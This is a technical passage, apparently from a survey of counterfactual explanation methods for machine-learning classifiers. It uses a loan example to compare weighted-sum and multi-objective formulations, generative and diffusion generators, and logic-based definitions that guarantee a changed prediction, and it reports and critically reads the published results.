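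The other two weights set the trade-off between sparsity and proximity, which is hard to judge in advance. With 10 features, changing one more feature adds a penalty of 0.02, the same as a fall of about 0.07 in proximity. With 100 features, the penalty is only a tenth of that, so the same weights favour sparsity much less when the data have more features.

### When a small change in weight changes the advice

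The conflict between sparsity and realism in the loan example shows how sensitive a weighted sum can be. Suppose the bank insists on approval but replaces the band with a penalty. Let e be the amount by which the gap between income and savings exceeds 0.5, or 0 for anyone inside the band. The program minimises

|x1| + |x2| + v·e

On the decision boundary, with an income rise of t, the total change is 1.25 + 0.25t, and the excess e is 0.75 − 1.75t until it reaches 0 at t = 3/7. Up to that point, raising income adds 0.25 per unit to the total change and reduces the penalty by 1.75v per unit. The two amounts are equal at v = 1/7, or about 0.143.

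Below that weight, income is never worth adding, and the program returns (0, 1.25). Above it, income is worth adding until the applicant reaches the band, and the program returns (3/7, 13/14). The bank would therefore advise the same applicant, with the same model and data, to change only her savings at a weight of 0.14 and both features at 0.15.

Some inputs are compromises between these two answers. For example, (0.2, 1.1) has a total change of 1.3 and an excess of 0.4, so it is more realistic than one answer and requires less change than the other. It ties with both at v = 1/7, but one of them is better at any other weight, so it is never the sole optimum.

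### What weighted sums cannot reach

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. These are the reasonable choices, in that improving one criterion means doing worse on another. In the last example, the front for total change and excess is the whole stretch between (0, 1.25) and (3/7, 13/14).

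A graph of the candidates, with one criterion on each axis and low values better, shows why a weighted sum can miss some of them. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Minimising the sum means moving this line outwards from the origin until it first touches a candidate. If the middle of the front bulges away from the origin, the front is non-convex and, whatever its slope, the line reaches another part of the front before the bulge. No choice of weights will therefore find the candidates in the bulge.

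Suppose a bank has three candidate counterfactuals that its model would approve. The first changes one feature and has an implausibility of 0.75, the second changes two and has 0.5, and the third changes three and has 0. None dominates another. A program picks the candidate with the lowest sum of the number of changes and v times the implausibility. The first candidate beats the second if v is below 4, and the third beats the second if v is above 2. Every weight is in at least one of those ranges, so the program never picks the second candidate. Yet an applicant who can make at most two changes, and wants the more realistic of the remaining options, would choose it.

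This is common with counts, because they take only whole values and so the front is a set of separate points. A smooth model can have the same problem. Suppose the program minimises the L2 distance plus μ times the probability of refusal, using the logistic curve to turn the loan score into a probability. The curve is almost flat at a score of −5, so small steps barely lower the probability of refusal. For any μ below about 1.6, the best solution is no change. Above that, the solution jumps to a step of at least 1.35, where the probability of approval is about 0.85. No value of μ gives (0.6, 0.8), the nearest approval, which requires a step of only 1.

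A program can reach the missing candidates by capping one criterion and minimising another. If it allows at most two changed features and then minimises implausibility, it returns the two-feature candidate. Someone still has to choose the cap, but an applicant can understand a limit of two changes and set it herself, which is much easier than choosing a value for v.

### Multiplying scores

CounterFlowNet, the generator from Furman and colleagues, gives each candidate four scores and multiplies them:

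R = R_v^λ_v × R_d^λ_d × R_p^λ_p × R_s^λ_s

R_v rewards validity, R_d closeness, R_p plausibility and R_s sparsity. Each score has an exponent between 0 and 1 that sets how much it matters, and an exponent of 0 removes that score from the product. A product seems stricter than a sum, because a score of zero on one condition makes the whole reward zero.

But most of these scores never reach zero. Closeness is exp(−‖x' − x‖), and sparsity is exp(−(k − 1)), where k is the number of changed features, so changing one feature scores 1. With two classes, the validity score is about 2q − ε, up to a maximum of 1, where q is the probability of the target class and ε is a margin. A candidate with q = 0.3 is invalid but still scores about 0.6. Furman and colleagues state that an invalid class brings the total reward to 0, but by their formula this happens only if q is at most ε/2. They chose a gradual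 score so that the program could learn from near misses.

In the loan example, with all exponents at 1, the L1 distance and a margin near zero, the reward is about 0.061 for (0, 1.25) and 0.091 for (0.6, 0.8). The first loses most of its reward because it is implausible, and the second because it changes an extra feature. The refused application (0.3, 0.4) still gets 0.028, nearly a third of the reward for (0.6, 0.8). Because refused applications can earn a reward, the program discards every candidate that the model does not put in the target class. This final filter guarantees validity, but it can leave no candidates to return.

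Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The logarithm of R_d is minus the distance, and that of R_s is minus the number of changes after the first. The candidate with the highest reward therefore minimises a weighted sum of distance, extra changes, implausibility and a term for validity. A program that returned only this candidate could miss parts of a non-convex front, as can any method that minimises a weighted sum.

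CounterFlowNet partly avoids this by sampling candidates. It builds each one by choosing a feature, then a new value for it, and repeating until it chooses to stop. Training adjusts these choices so that a candidate's probability is proportional to its reward. A candidate that is never the best can therefore still appear, though less often than the best one. The benefit shrinks if the user asks for few results, because the program keeps only the valid candidates with the highest rewards.

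Before each choice, the program blocks any step that would break a rule about which features may change, such as lowering a person's age. Every candidate therefore obeys the rules, so they are not part of the product. On the Adult census data, Furman and colleagues fixed sex, race, native country and marital status and let age and education only rise. With these rules, the average distance over numerical features rose from 0.22 to 0.28, and validity fell from 0.99 to 0.97. Hard constraints on single features seem to worsen the results fairly little here, though a person with few changeable features could fare much worse than the average.

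### Leaving the choice to the user

Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that nobody can sensibly balance these criteria before seeing the options. Their method, MOC, keeps four separate objectives:

- the distance from the prediction to the target range
- the average change per feature, with numerical changes scaled by the feature's range
- the number of changed features
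- the distance to the nearest recorded case

The method looks for the Pareto front of all four objectives. According to *counterfactuals*, the advantage is that the user can weigh the objectives after the search instead of before it.

MOC uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with a varied population of altered inputs. In each round it combines the features of some candidates, changes some features at random and resets a few to their original values to keep the changes sparse. It then sorts the candidates into layers, with the undominated ones first, and keeps the best for the next round. Among similarly ranked candidates, it favours those that differ most from the rest in their objective values and features. Two candidates with equal scores can therefore both survive if one changes the loan amount and the other its duration.

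MOC gives the user different kinds of advice to choose from, but does not guarantee that any of it is valid. Reaching the target is only one of the four objectives, so a candidate that misses it can stay on the front by being closer to x. The original input always belongs on the front, because nothing else has a distance of zero. MOC can push candidates that miss the target by more than a set amount into the last layers, which makes them less likely to survive.

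Dandl and colleagues tried this on German credit records with nine features. The applicant was a 22-year-old woman who wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months for a radio or television. A support vector machine gave her a 0.41 probability of being a good risk, and the target range was 0.5 to 1. MOC returned 136 candidates, and 82 were in the range. The other 54, about 40 per cent, fell outside it, even though the researchers had penalised candidates below 0.5.

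All 82 valid counterfactuals changed the duration of the loan, and 86 per cent changed the amount. None increased the duration or the amount. The applicant can see from this pattern that duration is the feature to reconsider first, without reading any counterfactual in full. However, the model's accuracy is only 0.64, so the pattern is better evidence about the model than about who repays.

A Pareto front can also become too large to be useful. When two random candidates are compared on two independent criteria, one beats the other on both criteria half of the time. With four criteria, one beats the other on all of them only one time in eight, so far fewer candidates are eliminated. Dandl and colleagues suggest plots that summarise the whole set, since a user may not want to inspect every member. A loan officer who has to put one explanation in a letter still needs a rule for choosing it,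 and that rule brings back the weights or caps that MOC avoided.

The genetic algorithm also finds only an approximation of the front. Its designers measure progress by the hypervolume, which is the size of the region of objective values dominated by the candidates found so far. The search can stop when the hypervolume no longer grows, but this does not prove that no better candidate exists.

### How methods compare on the same data

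Furman and colleagues measured validity, sparsity and plausibility for four methods on five data sets, each with a neural network as the model. The methods were DiCE, C-CHVAE, which searches the codes of a variational autoencoder, DiCoFlex, another generative method, and CounterFlowNet. The comparison is recent but not independent, because Furman is an author of both DiCoFlex and CounterFlowNet. Each cell in the table gives the score for changes to numerical features, then the LOF score for implausibility. Lower is better for both. (The LOF figures are presumably rescaled, since an ordinary case has a plain LOF of about 1.)

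| Data set | DiCE | C-CHVAE | DiCoFlex | CounterFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 0.50 / 0.17 | 0.98 / 0.22 | 0.97 / 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.20 |
| Bank marketing | 0.66 / 0.11 | 0.97 / 0.15 | 0.95 / 0.16 | 0.38 / 0.21 |
| Credit-card default | 0.77 / 0.24 | 0.97 / 0.33 | 0.97 / 0.39 | 0.19 / 0.34 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.68 / 0.05 | 0.96 / 0.57 | 0.96 / 0.53 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Lending Club | 0.79 / 0.03 | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.94 / 0.05 | 0.29 / 0.21 |

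The methods hardly differ in validity, which was 1.00 everywhere except for CounterFlowNet on the credit-card data (0.96) and on Lending Club (0.94). The other two conditions conflict, much as they do in the loan example. CounterFlowNet changed the numerical features least on all five data sets, but DiCE produced the most plausible counterfactuals on all five. CounterFlowNet's counterfactuals were the least plausible of the four methods on the bank and Lending Club data.

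DiCE's results were plausible probably because the researchers used a version that looks up candidates in the training data with an index called a KD-tree. Recorded cases are seldom outliers, but they tend to differ from the applicant in many numerical features at once. C-CHVAE and DiCoFlex generate a whole new input, which may be why they altered nearly every numerical feature.

The sparsity result in the table is also less clear than it appears, because it covers only numerical features. DiCE changed categorical features less than CounterFlowNet did on every data set, with scores of 0.05 against 0.27 on the census data and 0.04 against 0.63 on Give Me Some Credit. Furman and colleagues describe the difference as slight. An applicant who finds it harder to change her job type than her savings might well prefer the DiCE counterfactuals.

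In a second comparison, the researchers divided every numerical feature into four intervals and did not report plausibility. On the German credit data, two methods from other groups, COPA and MCCE, produced valid counterfactuals in only 44.0 and 48.7 per cent of cases respectively, while CounterFlowNet did so in 99.5 per cent. DiCE-R, a version of DiCE, reached 100 per cent on all four data sets, and its counterfactuals were also the sparsest on each.

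Furman and colleagues nonetheless rank CounterFlowNet first, because they combine sparsity with diversity (how much the counterfactuals offered for one case differ from each other), and DiCE-R scored poorly on diversity. DiCE-R also satisfied the rules about single features in only 85 to 99 per cent of cases, against 100 per cent for CounterFlowNet. Diversity doesn't matter to an applicant who receives a single explanation, so DiCE-R would be the better method for that applicant whenever its answer obeys the rules. A user who wants several options to choose from has good reason to accept the ranking.

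## A generative model trained on all three conditions

Most of the methods described so far run a new search for every applicant. Van Looveren and colleagues replace the search with a neural network, the generator, which they train once on many instances. Training minimises a loss with a term for each of the target prediction, the distance from x and the resemblance to real data. The trained generator then produces a counterfactual for a new instance in a single forward pass, a run from input to output with no optimisation.

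### One pass through the generator

To explain a prediction, a program takes these steps:

1. It runs the model on the original instance x to get the present prediction, M(x).
2. It sets the target prediction y_T, either by a rule or at the user's request.
3. It passes x, M(x) and y_T to the generator G, with some random noise z if the user wants varied results.
4. G returns either the counterfactual x' or a perturbation δ, which the program adds to x to get x' = x + δ.
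5. It runs the model on x' to get the new prediction, M(x').

In the loan example, G would receive the application (0, 0), the current prediction "refuse" and the target "approve", and it might return (0.6, 0.8). A perturbation is convenient for a heart trace, which consists only of numbers, but makes less sense for marital status, so the generator for census records returns x' directly.

These steps do not guarantee that M(x') equals y_T. If the last step shows a refusal, the program can try again with different noise or fall back on a search, but the generator does not correct its output.

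### The three terms of the loss

Training minimises the sum

L_M + L_lp + L_χ

- L_M is a weight times the gap between M(x') and y_T, such as cross-entropy.
- L_lp is a weight times the distance between x and x', usually the L1 distance.
- L_χ is a penalty on counterfactuals that do not resemble the training data, whose distribution the paper calls χ.

All three are soft penalties, so their weights affect whether the output is valid. Suppose a generator for the loan example had only the first two terms, with a weight of 1 on cross-entropy and w on the L1 distance. Extra savings reduce the loss while 4(1 − q) exceeds w, where q is the probability of approval, so the best output has q = 1 − w/4. With w = 1, savings rise by about 1.52 and the probability reaches 0.75. With w = 2, the output is (0, 1.25), which is on the boundary. With w = 3, savings rise by only 0.98 and the model still predicts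 refusal. With w = 4, the generator returns the application unchanged.

Van Looveren and colleagues set the distance weight to 10 for census records and 2 for faces and heart traces. These weights cannot be compared with w in the loan example because their effect depends on feature scaling and the third term.

Training follows the gradient of the loss, and the gradient of L_M passes through M, so either M has to be differentiable or someone has to train a differentiable imitation of it. After training, the program only needs M's predictions.

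### Realism from a second network

For L_χ, the researchers mainly use a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), in which G learns to produce instances that a discriminator D takes for real. "Conditional" means that D also receives a prediction with each instance: M(x) for a real instance and y_T for a counterfactual. In its basic form, the generator minimises the average of

log(1 − D(x', y_T))

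which falls as D becomes more confident that x' is real. If the generator returned the refused application (0, 0) with the target "approve", D could easily recognise it as generated, because no real application at (0, 0) comes with an approval. This term therefore moves the output towards the target class as well as towards real data in general.

D learns the classes from the model's predictions, so the method needs no true labels. The target class in training consists of the cases the model approves, including those it approves by mistake. If the model wrongly approves a group of applicants who later default, a counterfactual that resembles them satisfies D. D therefore enforces a weaker condition than the class-conditional one, which depends on the true classes.

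For faces and heart traces, L_χ has another part, the cycle-consistency loss:

‖x − G(x', M(x'), M(x), z)‖₁

This term measures how far the result is from x when the generator is run a second time, starting from the counterfactual and asking for the original prediction. A generator that turned every serious face into the same smiling face would do badly, because it could not recover the different originals. To do well, a generator has to leave identity, hair and background recognisable. The version for census records omits this term.

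Van Looveren and colleagues also propose a variant for heart traces that has no discriminator, but they report no scores for it. An encoder compresses x into a code, and a decoder turns the code, M(x) and y_T into a perturbation. L_χ is then the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the counterfactuals and the training instances that the model assigns to the target class.

### Training once or searching each time

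A trained generator saves time only if it explains enough cases to make up for the time spent training it. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, timed several methods on the same computer. For 100 people in the Adult census data, the search method of Wachter and colleagues took 1.1 seconds, while CounterNet, a generator that needs one forward pass, took 0.2 seconds. Furman and colleagues needed up to ten hours to train their generator, CounterFlowNet, on each data set. In ten hours, the search method could explain predictions for about 3.3 million people at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured. This figure is rough because the hardware differed, but speed seems a weak reason to train a generator for small tables.

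Speed is a much better reason to train such a model for images. DiME, a method that guides an image model with the classifier's gradient, has an inner loop whose computation grows with the square of the number of steps. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) note in *CounterFlow* that a later version, FastDiME, is about 20 times faster but still much slower than a single forward pass.

A search also adapts immediately when the model changes. The generator learned from the old model's predictions, so if the bank retrains its model, the generator may still produce counterfactuals based on the old decision boundary. The bank would have to retrain the generator or at least check how many of its counterfactuals are still valid.

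A search minimises the loss for one applicant at a time, while a generator minimises the average loss over everyone in the training data. An applicant with an unusual record contributes little to that average, so the generator may give them a poor counterfactual even when a good one exists.

### The experiments of 2021

Van Looveren and colleagues tested the method on faces, electrocardiograms and census records. The face dataset, CelebA, contains more than 200,000 photographs, and the classifier, which sorted faces into four classes by age and smiling, was 81.8 per cent accurate. The baseline was the Born Identity Network (BIN), another GAN, which reuses part of the classifier inside its generator and needs true labels for training.

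The main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in two sets of images. On 50,000 counterfactuals, the new generator scored 5.76 and BIN scored 96.56, where lower is better. BIN tended to add much the same smile to every face, whereas the new generator adapted the smile to the face. The researchers trained BIN themselves and needed an extra penalty to make its training work, so part of the gap may come from a poor fit between BIN and their setup.

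The heart data consist of 5,000 beats from one patient with severe heart failure. A classifier labelled the beats normal or abnormal with 99 per cent accuracy, and the researchers kept 500 for testing. For these data, the baseline was CFProto, which runs a separate search for each instance, guided by a prototype, a representative point of a class. On the Adult census data, which have eight categorical and four numerical features, they compared the generator with both CFProto and DiCE.

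Lower is better throughout the table. The L1 column for the census data covers only numerical features.

| Data and method | MMD², all | MMD², class 0 | MMD², class 1 | L1 distance | Categories changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, CFProto | 0.027 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.45 | – |
| Heart, generator | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.15 | 0.57 | – |
| Census, DiCE | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.311 | 0.425 |
| Census, CFProto | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.092 | 0.124 | 4.95 |
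| Census, generator | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.065 | 2.13 |

On the heart data, CFProto's counterfactuals were closer to the originals than the generator's and, taken together, more like real heartbeats. But they looked less like real beats of their new class, because CFProto changed the prediction while leaving the trace looking like its old class. For example, a normal beat altered slightly so that the model classifies it as abnormal still looks like a real normal beat.

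On the census data, the generator had the best MMD scores and made the smallest numerical changes. DiCE changed far fewer categories, an average of 0.425 per person, so more than half of its counterfactuals must have changed none. However, its counterfactuals looked less like the people the model puts in the higher bracket.

### Checking the results against the definition

None of the paper's three results tables gives the share of counterfactuals that reached the target. This matters because a generator that returned every instance unchanged would get a perfect score in every column above, since its distances would be zero and its outputs would match the real data exactly. The failure would not show up in the class scores either, because the researchers grouped counterfactuals by the class the model gave them, and a failed one would be counted under its old class. Unchanged photographs would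 also score very well on FID.

The generator clearly did more than this. The paper includes a scatter plot of target and actual predictions on the census data, and all 20 census examples in its appendix crossed to the other class. But these do not give a validity rate, so a reader cannot tell whether the generator failed for one person in a hundred or one in ten.

The examples are also less sparse than the average of 2.13 categories suggests, since that figure leaves out numerical features. The ten examples that move someone from the lower income bracket to the higher one change 5.2 of the 12 features on average. In four of them, working hours fall by exactly one (from 40 to 39, for example), probably because the generator's output is imprecise. The L1 penalty keeps such changes small, but the network produces every number afresh and has no step that sets a change to exactly zero.

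Other examples are unrealistic. Four of the ten examples in the opposite direction have a negative capital gain, of −2, −2, −5 or −10, although the data record losses in a separate column. A discriminator can hardly distinguish −2 from 0 when the feature goes up to 99,999, so the penalty for this impossible value is tiny. A program could correct it by replacing negative values with zero.

The changes to age are a different problem. One counterfactual turns a 25-year-old into a 55-year-old and also changes marital status, relationship, capital gain and working hours. All ten examples that raise the predicted income make the person older and married. The resulting profile may be realistic, but the loss doesn't limit which features can change, so the profile may not describe someone the original person could become.

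One counterfactual in which income falls changes the person's race, age, relationship, capital gain and hours. An auditor cannot conclude that the model's prediction depended on race, because the other changes may have been enough to alter it. Restoring the original race and running the model again would show whether the change in race was necessary.

Restoring fixed features after the generator has run can change the prediction away from the target. If the loan generator returns (0.6, 0.8) but the applicant's income cannot change, restoring income gives (0, 0.8), for which the model predicts refusal. The generator has to be trained with this restriction so that it raises savings to 1.25 instead.

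### Later generators

FCx, from Markou and colleagues, CounterFlowNet and the diffusion method of Zhang and colleagues all report validity rates and can keep chosen features fixed. They handle the three conditions differently:

| Method | Target prediction | Size or number of changes | Realism | Validity, Adult census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCx | hinge loss | penalties on distance and number of changes | Local Outlier Factor of the codes | 100% |
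| CounterFlowNet | reward for target-class probability | rewards for closeness and few changes | Local Outlier Factor of x' | 100% |
| Tabular diffusion | classifier gradient at each step | distance gradient at each step | denoiser trained on real records | 94% |

The rates come from separate studies with different classifiers and versions of the data, so they do not rank the methods.

#### FCx: more penalties

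FCx is a variational autoencoder with a seven-part loss. It restores fixed features, such as race, before it queries the classifier, which avoids the problem with (0, 0.8). It also penalises a counterfactual that lowers a person's age, or that gives them more education without making them older. Another penalty checks how features vary together against a causal graph estimated from the data.

On the Adult data, FCx changed about 4.6 of nine features, while a random-search version of DiCE changed 3.47. In the version trained with the age rule alone, 74.91 per cent of counterfactuals obeyed it, so a quarter still made the person younger. The version with the rule for education and age reached 82.92 per cent. DiCE reached about 12 per cent on either rule, so the penalties clearly help, but the results do not support the paper's claim to guarantee feasibility. Taking the larger of the old and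 new ages before each query would enforce the age rule completely.

The realism term uses the Local Outlier Factor, which by the paper's definition compares each counterfactual with other counterfactuals, not with recorded people. A group of equally unrealistic counterfactuals could therefore score well if they were close together. Adding the term to a basic version of FCx that already had a sparsity penalty also raised the training time per pass through the Adult data from about 3 to 43 seconds.

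#### CounterFlowNet: one feature at a time

CounterFlowNet edits one feature at a time, choosing each new value from up to 64 intervals. Any feature it doesn't select keeps its exact original value, so imprecision does not cause stray changes, such as 40 hours becoming 39. Training requires a reward for each finished candidate but no gradient from the model being explained, so that model can be a black box that returns probabilities.

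Users can forbid certain edits without retraining the network, with little loss of validity. Under the strictest census rules, validity was 0.97, compared with 0.99 when Furman and colleagues trained the network under those rules. Without such rules, age was the second most frequently changed feature, and one example for a credit model lowers a person's age from 45 to 21.

Both counterfactuals for a 25-year-old man in the census data change his relationship to "Wife" and leave his sex as "Male". Rules about single features cannot exclude this combination, and the plausibility reward only makes it less likely.

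In another credit example, the person becomes a low risk when their age is raised to 56 and their late payments increase. Either the model has a fault, or the higher age was enough and the extra late payments were unnecessary. Removing them and running the model again would show which explanation is right.

#### Diffusion: realism first

A diffusion model learns to reconstruct real records from noisy ones in many small steps. To produce a counterfactual, the method of Zhang and colleagues adds noise to the applicant's record and then removes it. At each step it also follows the classifier's gradient towards the target and, for numerical features, a gradient back towards x. Categories have no gradient, so the method temporarily replaces each one with continuous weights. The denoiser learns only from the data, so a bank that retrains its classifier can keep the same denoiser if the new classifier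 is also differentiable.

Validity was 0.99 on three of the four data sets and 0.94 on the Adult data. When the researchers fixed one feature, validity fell to 0.86 on the Adult data and 0.94 on Give Me Some Credit but hardly changed on the other two. To measure realism, they compared how well two autoencoders reconstructed x', one trained on the target class and one on the original class. The target-class autoencoder had the smaller error on all four data sets.

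The method has no term for the number of changed features, and the paper does not report that number. On the Lending Club data, the classifier's decision depended mainly on an applicant's credit score and little on the length of the loan. The other methods mostly left the length unchanged, as sparsity requires. The diffusion method also changed the length, so that its counterfactuals matched the usual loan lengths in the target class. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it does make the records more typical, but applicants who followed them would be changing something that the classifier barely uses.

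#### Images and graphs

Diffusion methods for images have to limit their changes in other ways. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to find the regions that matter most to the prediction and changes only those. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) also aims for sparse, in-distribution counterfactuals, but for graphs of nodes and links. It records the noise from which the diffusion model would rebuild the original graph, then replays that noise with a new target, so that parts unrelated to the target tend to stay the same.

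Good image quality does not ensure validity here either. Bender and colleagues tested four diffusion methods on images of faces. The methods changed the prediction of a smile classifier in 81 to 100 per cent of attempts, but that of a blond-hair classifier in only 51 to 92 per cent.

CounterFlow, unrelated to CounterFlowNet, is closer to the original idea of one trained generator. It pairs each training image with a similar image from the target class and learns the direction of the straight path between them. To explain a new image, it follows the learned directions from that image. Pairing similar images keeps the changes small, ending each path at a real image makes the results realistic, and a cross-entropy loss pushes them towards the target prediction. One network handles every pair of classes, whereas an earlier GAN method needed a separate set of networks for each pair, or 45 sets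 for ten classes. Sevellec and colleagues start from a definition with hard constraints on the prediction and the class-conditional density, but their training replaces both with averages over the data, so a user still has to check each counterfactual.

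## Logical definitions that guarantee the changed prediction

Running the model on a generated counterfactual shows the prediction for that input only. If a refused applicant makes every change in her counterfactual but also moves house before she reapplies, the check does not show whether the bank would still approve her. Researchers who define explanations in formal logic have tried to extend the claim that the prediction changes to more than one input, and to prove it.

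### All the closest worlds

Stalnaker and Lewis, whose analysis Wachter and colleagues adapted, read "if A were true, B would be true" as a claim about possible worlds. It holds when B is true in all the closest worlds to ours where A is true. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, carry this over to classifiers with yes-or-no features. Every possible input is a world, the original instance x is the actual world, and the distance between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ. "If A were true, the model would predict c" then means

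M(z) = c for every input z in closest(x, A)

where closest(x, A) contains the inputs that satisfy A and differ from x on the fewest features.

One example is a bank that approves people who are employed and are either male or own their home. It refuses an employed woman who rents a flat in the city centre. The statement "if she were male or owned her home, the bank would approve" is true, because the bank approves both of the closest inputs that meet the condition, one that changes only her gender and one that changes only her ownership. The statement "if she lived outside the centre or owned her home, the bank would approve" is false, because one of its two closest inputs describes a woman who rents outside the centre, and the bank refuses her too.

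This reading also explains why a counterfactual need not mention the features that stay the same, since the closest input leaves them alone.

*Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning* (2016) describes an alternative to counting changed features when deciding which worlds are closest. One world is closer than another only if it preserves everything the other does and something more. For the bank that accepts either a guarantor or a permanent job with a local address, counting makes the guarantor the only closest approval. Under the alternative definition, both approvals are closest because both are subset-minimal.

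*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) turns the closest-world reading into an explanation that a program can compute. Of the inputs with a different prediction, the program finds all those at the smallest distance from x and joins their descriptions with "or". For the loan applicant, the result is "savings at least 1.25 higher, or income at least 1.67 higher".

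The paper's example is a model with three binary inputs that outputs 1 when (x1 and x2) or x3 is true. For the original instance, (1, 0, 0), the output is 0. Switching either the second or the third bit changes the output to 1, but switching the first does not. The closest-world explanation is therefore "x2 = 1 or x3 = 1".

This does not guarantee a changed prediction for every input with x2 = 1. The input (0, 1, 0) still gives 0, but the closest-world reading excludes it because it differs from the original in two features.

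### Three explanations made of features

Ignatiev and colleagues relate this to two older kinds of explanation, each a set of features. In the formulas, F is the set of all features, and z_S = x_S means that z and x have the same values for the features in S.

An abductive explanation is a set of features α whose present values are enough for the present prediction, whatever the other features are:

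∀z: z_α = x_α ⇒ M(z) = M(x)

A contrastive explanation is a set of features β such that changing only those features can alter the prediction:

∃z: z_(F∖β) = x_(F∖β) and M(z) ≠ M(x)

Both sets must also be subset-minimal. An abductive explanation has to block every possible change to the prediction, so it contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. Liu and Lorini also use contrastive explanations to detect bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, can alter it, and they prove that this happens exactly when some contrastive explanation consists only of protected features. The refusal of the woman who rents is biased in this sense.

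The new kind is the conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It has three parts: a set γ of changed features, a witness x', which differs from x only on γ, and a support δ, a set of other features that must keep their original values. Together they guarantee a different prediction:

∀z: z_γ = x'_γ and z_δ = x_δ ⇒ M(z) ≠ M(x)

In the targeted version, the last part becomes M(z) = y_T. Features that are in neither γ nor δ can take any value. The table lists all four explanations of the output 0 at (1, 0, 0).

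| Explanation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closest-world | x2 = 1 or x3 = 1 | the output is 1 at both of the closest inputs that satisfy this |
| Abductive | {x2, x3} | while both are 0, the output is 0 |
| Contrastive | {x2} and, separately, {x3} | changing either one alone can give 1 |
| Conjunctive counterfactual, first | change x2, keep x1, x3 free | the output is 1 at (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) |
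| Conjunctive counterfactual, second | change x3, x1 and x2 free | the output is 1 at all four inputs with x3 = 1 |

The support in the first conjunctive explanation excludes (0, 1, 0), the input that the closest-world explanation ignored.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the changed features, γ, are always a contrastive explanation and that every contrastive explanation can serve as γ, so γ alone adds nothing to the existing definition. The guarantee may also cover only one point. If the support contains every unchanged feature, the only input left is the witness, which is an ordinary counterfactual. How much the guarantee covers depends on how small a support the program can find.

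### The algorithm

The program first looks for a contrastive explanation. It starts with every feature free to change and goes through them one at a time. For each, it uses a solver to check whether the prediction can still change if that feature returns to its original value. If so, the program keeps the feature at that value and stores the altered input that the solver found. At the end, the features still free to change are γ, and the stored input is the witness.

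The second step starts with all the witness's values fixed. For each unchanged feature in turn, the solver checks whether every input that agrees with the other fixed values gets the same prediction as the witness. If so, the program frees that feature. The unchanged features that stay fixed form the support.

Suppose the program takes the three bits in the order x1, x2, x3. With x1 back at its original value of 1, changing the other two can still give an output of 1, so x1 does not need to change. With x2 also back at 0, changing x3 is still enough, so x2 does not need to change either. Returning x3 to 0 would restore the original input, so x3 has to change and the witness is (1, 0, 1). The second step can release both x1 and x2, which leaves an empty support. In the order x3, x2, x1, the program instead finds that x2 has to change, and the witness is (1, 1, 0). The second step can then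 release x3 but not x1, because (0, 1, 0) gives 0. Each run needs five checks, and in general a run needs at most two per feature.

The second step never tries to release a changed feature, because doing so would lose the guarantee of the new prediction. If the guarantee survived, the new prediction would hold for every value of that feature, including its original one. Setting every released feature to its original value would then produce an input that has the new prediction but differs from x on only some of γ. This is impossible, because the first step has already established that no smaller part of γ can change the prediction.

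(One of the paper's other propositions is too strong as printed. It rules out any abductive explanation of the witness that lies within the changed features, but x3 = 1 is exactly that in the paper's own example. The proof works only for a proper subset, and the algorithm does not rely on the claim.)

Between the two steps, the program can move the witness away from the decision boundary by changing only the features in γ. In the loan example, suppose the applicant's income could fall by at most 1. At the witness (0, 1.25), she would lose the approval if her income fell at all, so income must be in the support. At (0, 2), she would be approved even if her income fell by 1, so the support can be empty. A margin on the target therefore makes the guarantee cover more inputs and also protects against small changes in the model.

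### The experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 21 tabular data sets with 7 to 60 features, explaining up to 200 predictions from each and 3,755 in all. They did this for ensembles of shallow decision trees and for ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. They translated the tree ensembles into weighted logical conditions and encoded the networks, which had hidden layers of only 16 and 8 units, as mixed-integer linear programs.

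On the tree ensembles, the new method took 2.1 seconds on average and always finished. Listing all the closest inputs hit the 300-second limit in 428 cases, or 11 per cent. The listing took at least 52 seconds on average, but its median was 2.2 seconds, so it is practical for many predictions. The length of the list can be a bigger problem than the time. Completed runs found a median of 19 closest inputs and a maximum of 17,697, and few applicants could use a list that long. The researchers did not try to list all the closest inputs on the networks, where features are continuous and there can be infinitely many. The new method took 0.31 seconds on average there.

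They also compared it with three methods that return a single point. The table gives the average number of changed features, counting only the cases where the other method's point changed the prediction.

| Model | Point method | Changed by point method | Changed by new method | New method changed no more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | DiCE | 2.31 | 1.97 | 87.2% |
| Trees | Growing Spheres | 3.51 | 1.97 | 95.3% |
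| Trees | Wachter | 20.59 | 1.97 | 100% |
| Networks | DiCE | 2.08 | 2.06 | 79.9% |
| Networks | Growing Spheres | 9.84 | 1.88 | 97.2% |
| Networks | Wachter | 20.12 | 1.98 | 99.7% |

The rows for Wachter's method are weak evidence about sparsity. The implementation minimised a scaled L1 distance from a random starting point, so many features probably ended up slightly different from their original values. DiCE is the serious competitor. It was faster than the new method on the trees, at 0.48 seconds, and changed almost exactly the same number of features on the networks. On four of the 21 data sets, DiCE changed fewer features than the new method for more than half of the network's predictions. This is possible because the new method's sets of changes are only subset-minimal.

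The supports are much larger than the sets of changed features. On the trees, an explanation changed about two features and kept about eight fixed, which left 58 per cent of the features free. That figure includes features that the model never uses, which are automatically free. One ensemble, for example, used only 1 of its 58 features. Among the features the models used, 49 per cent were free.

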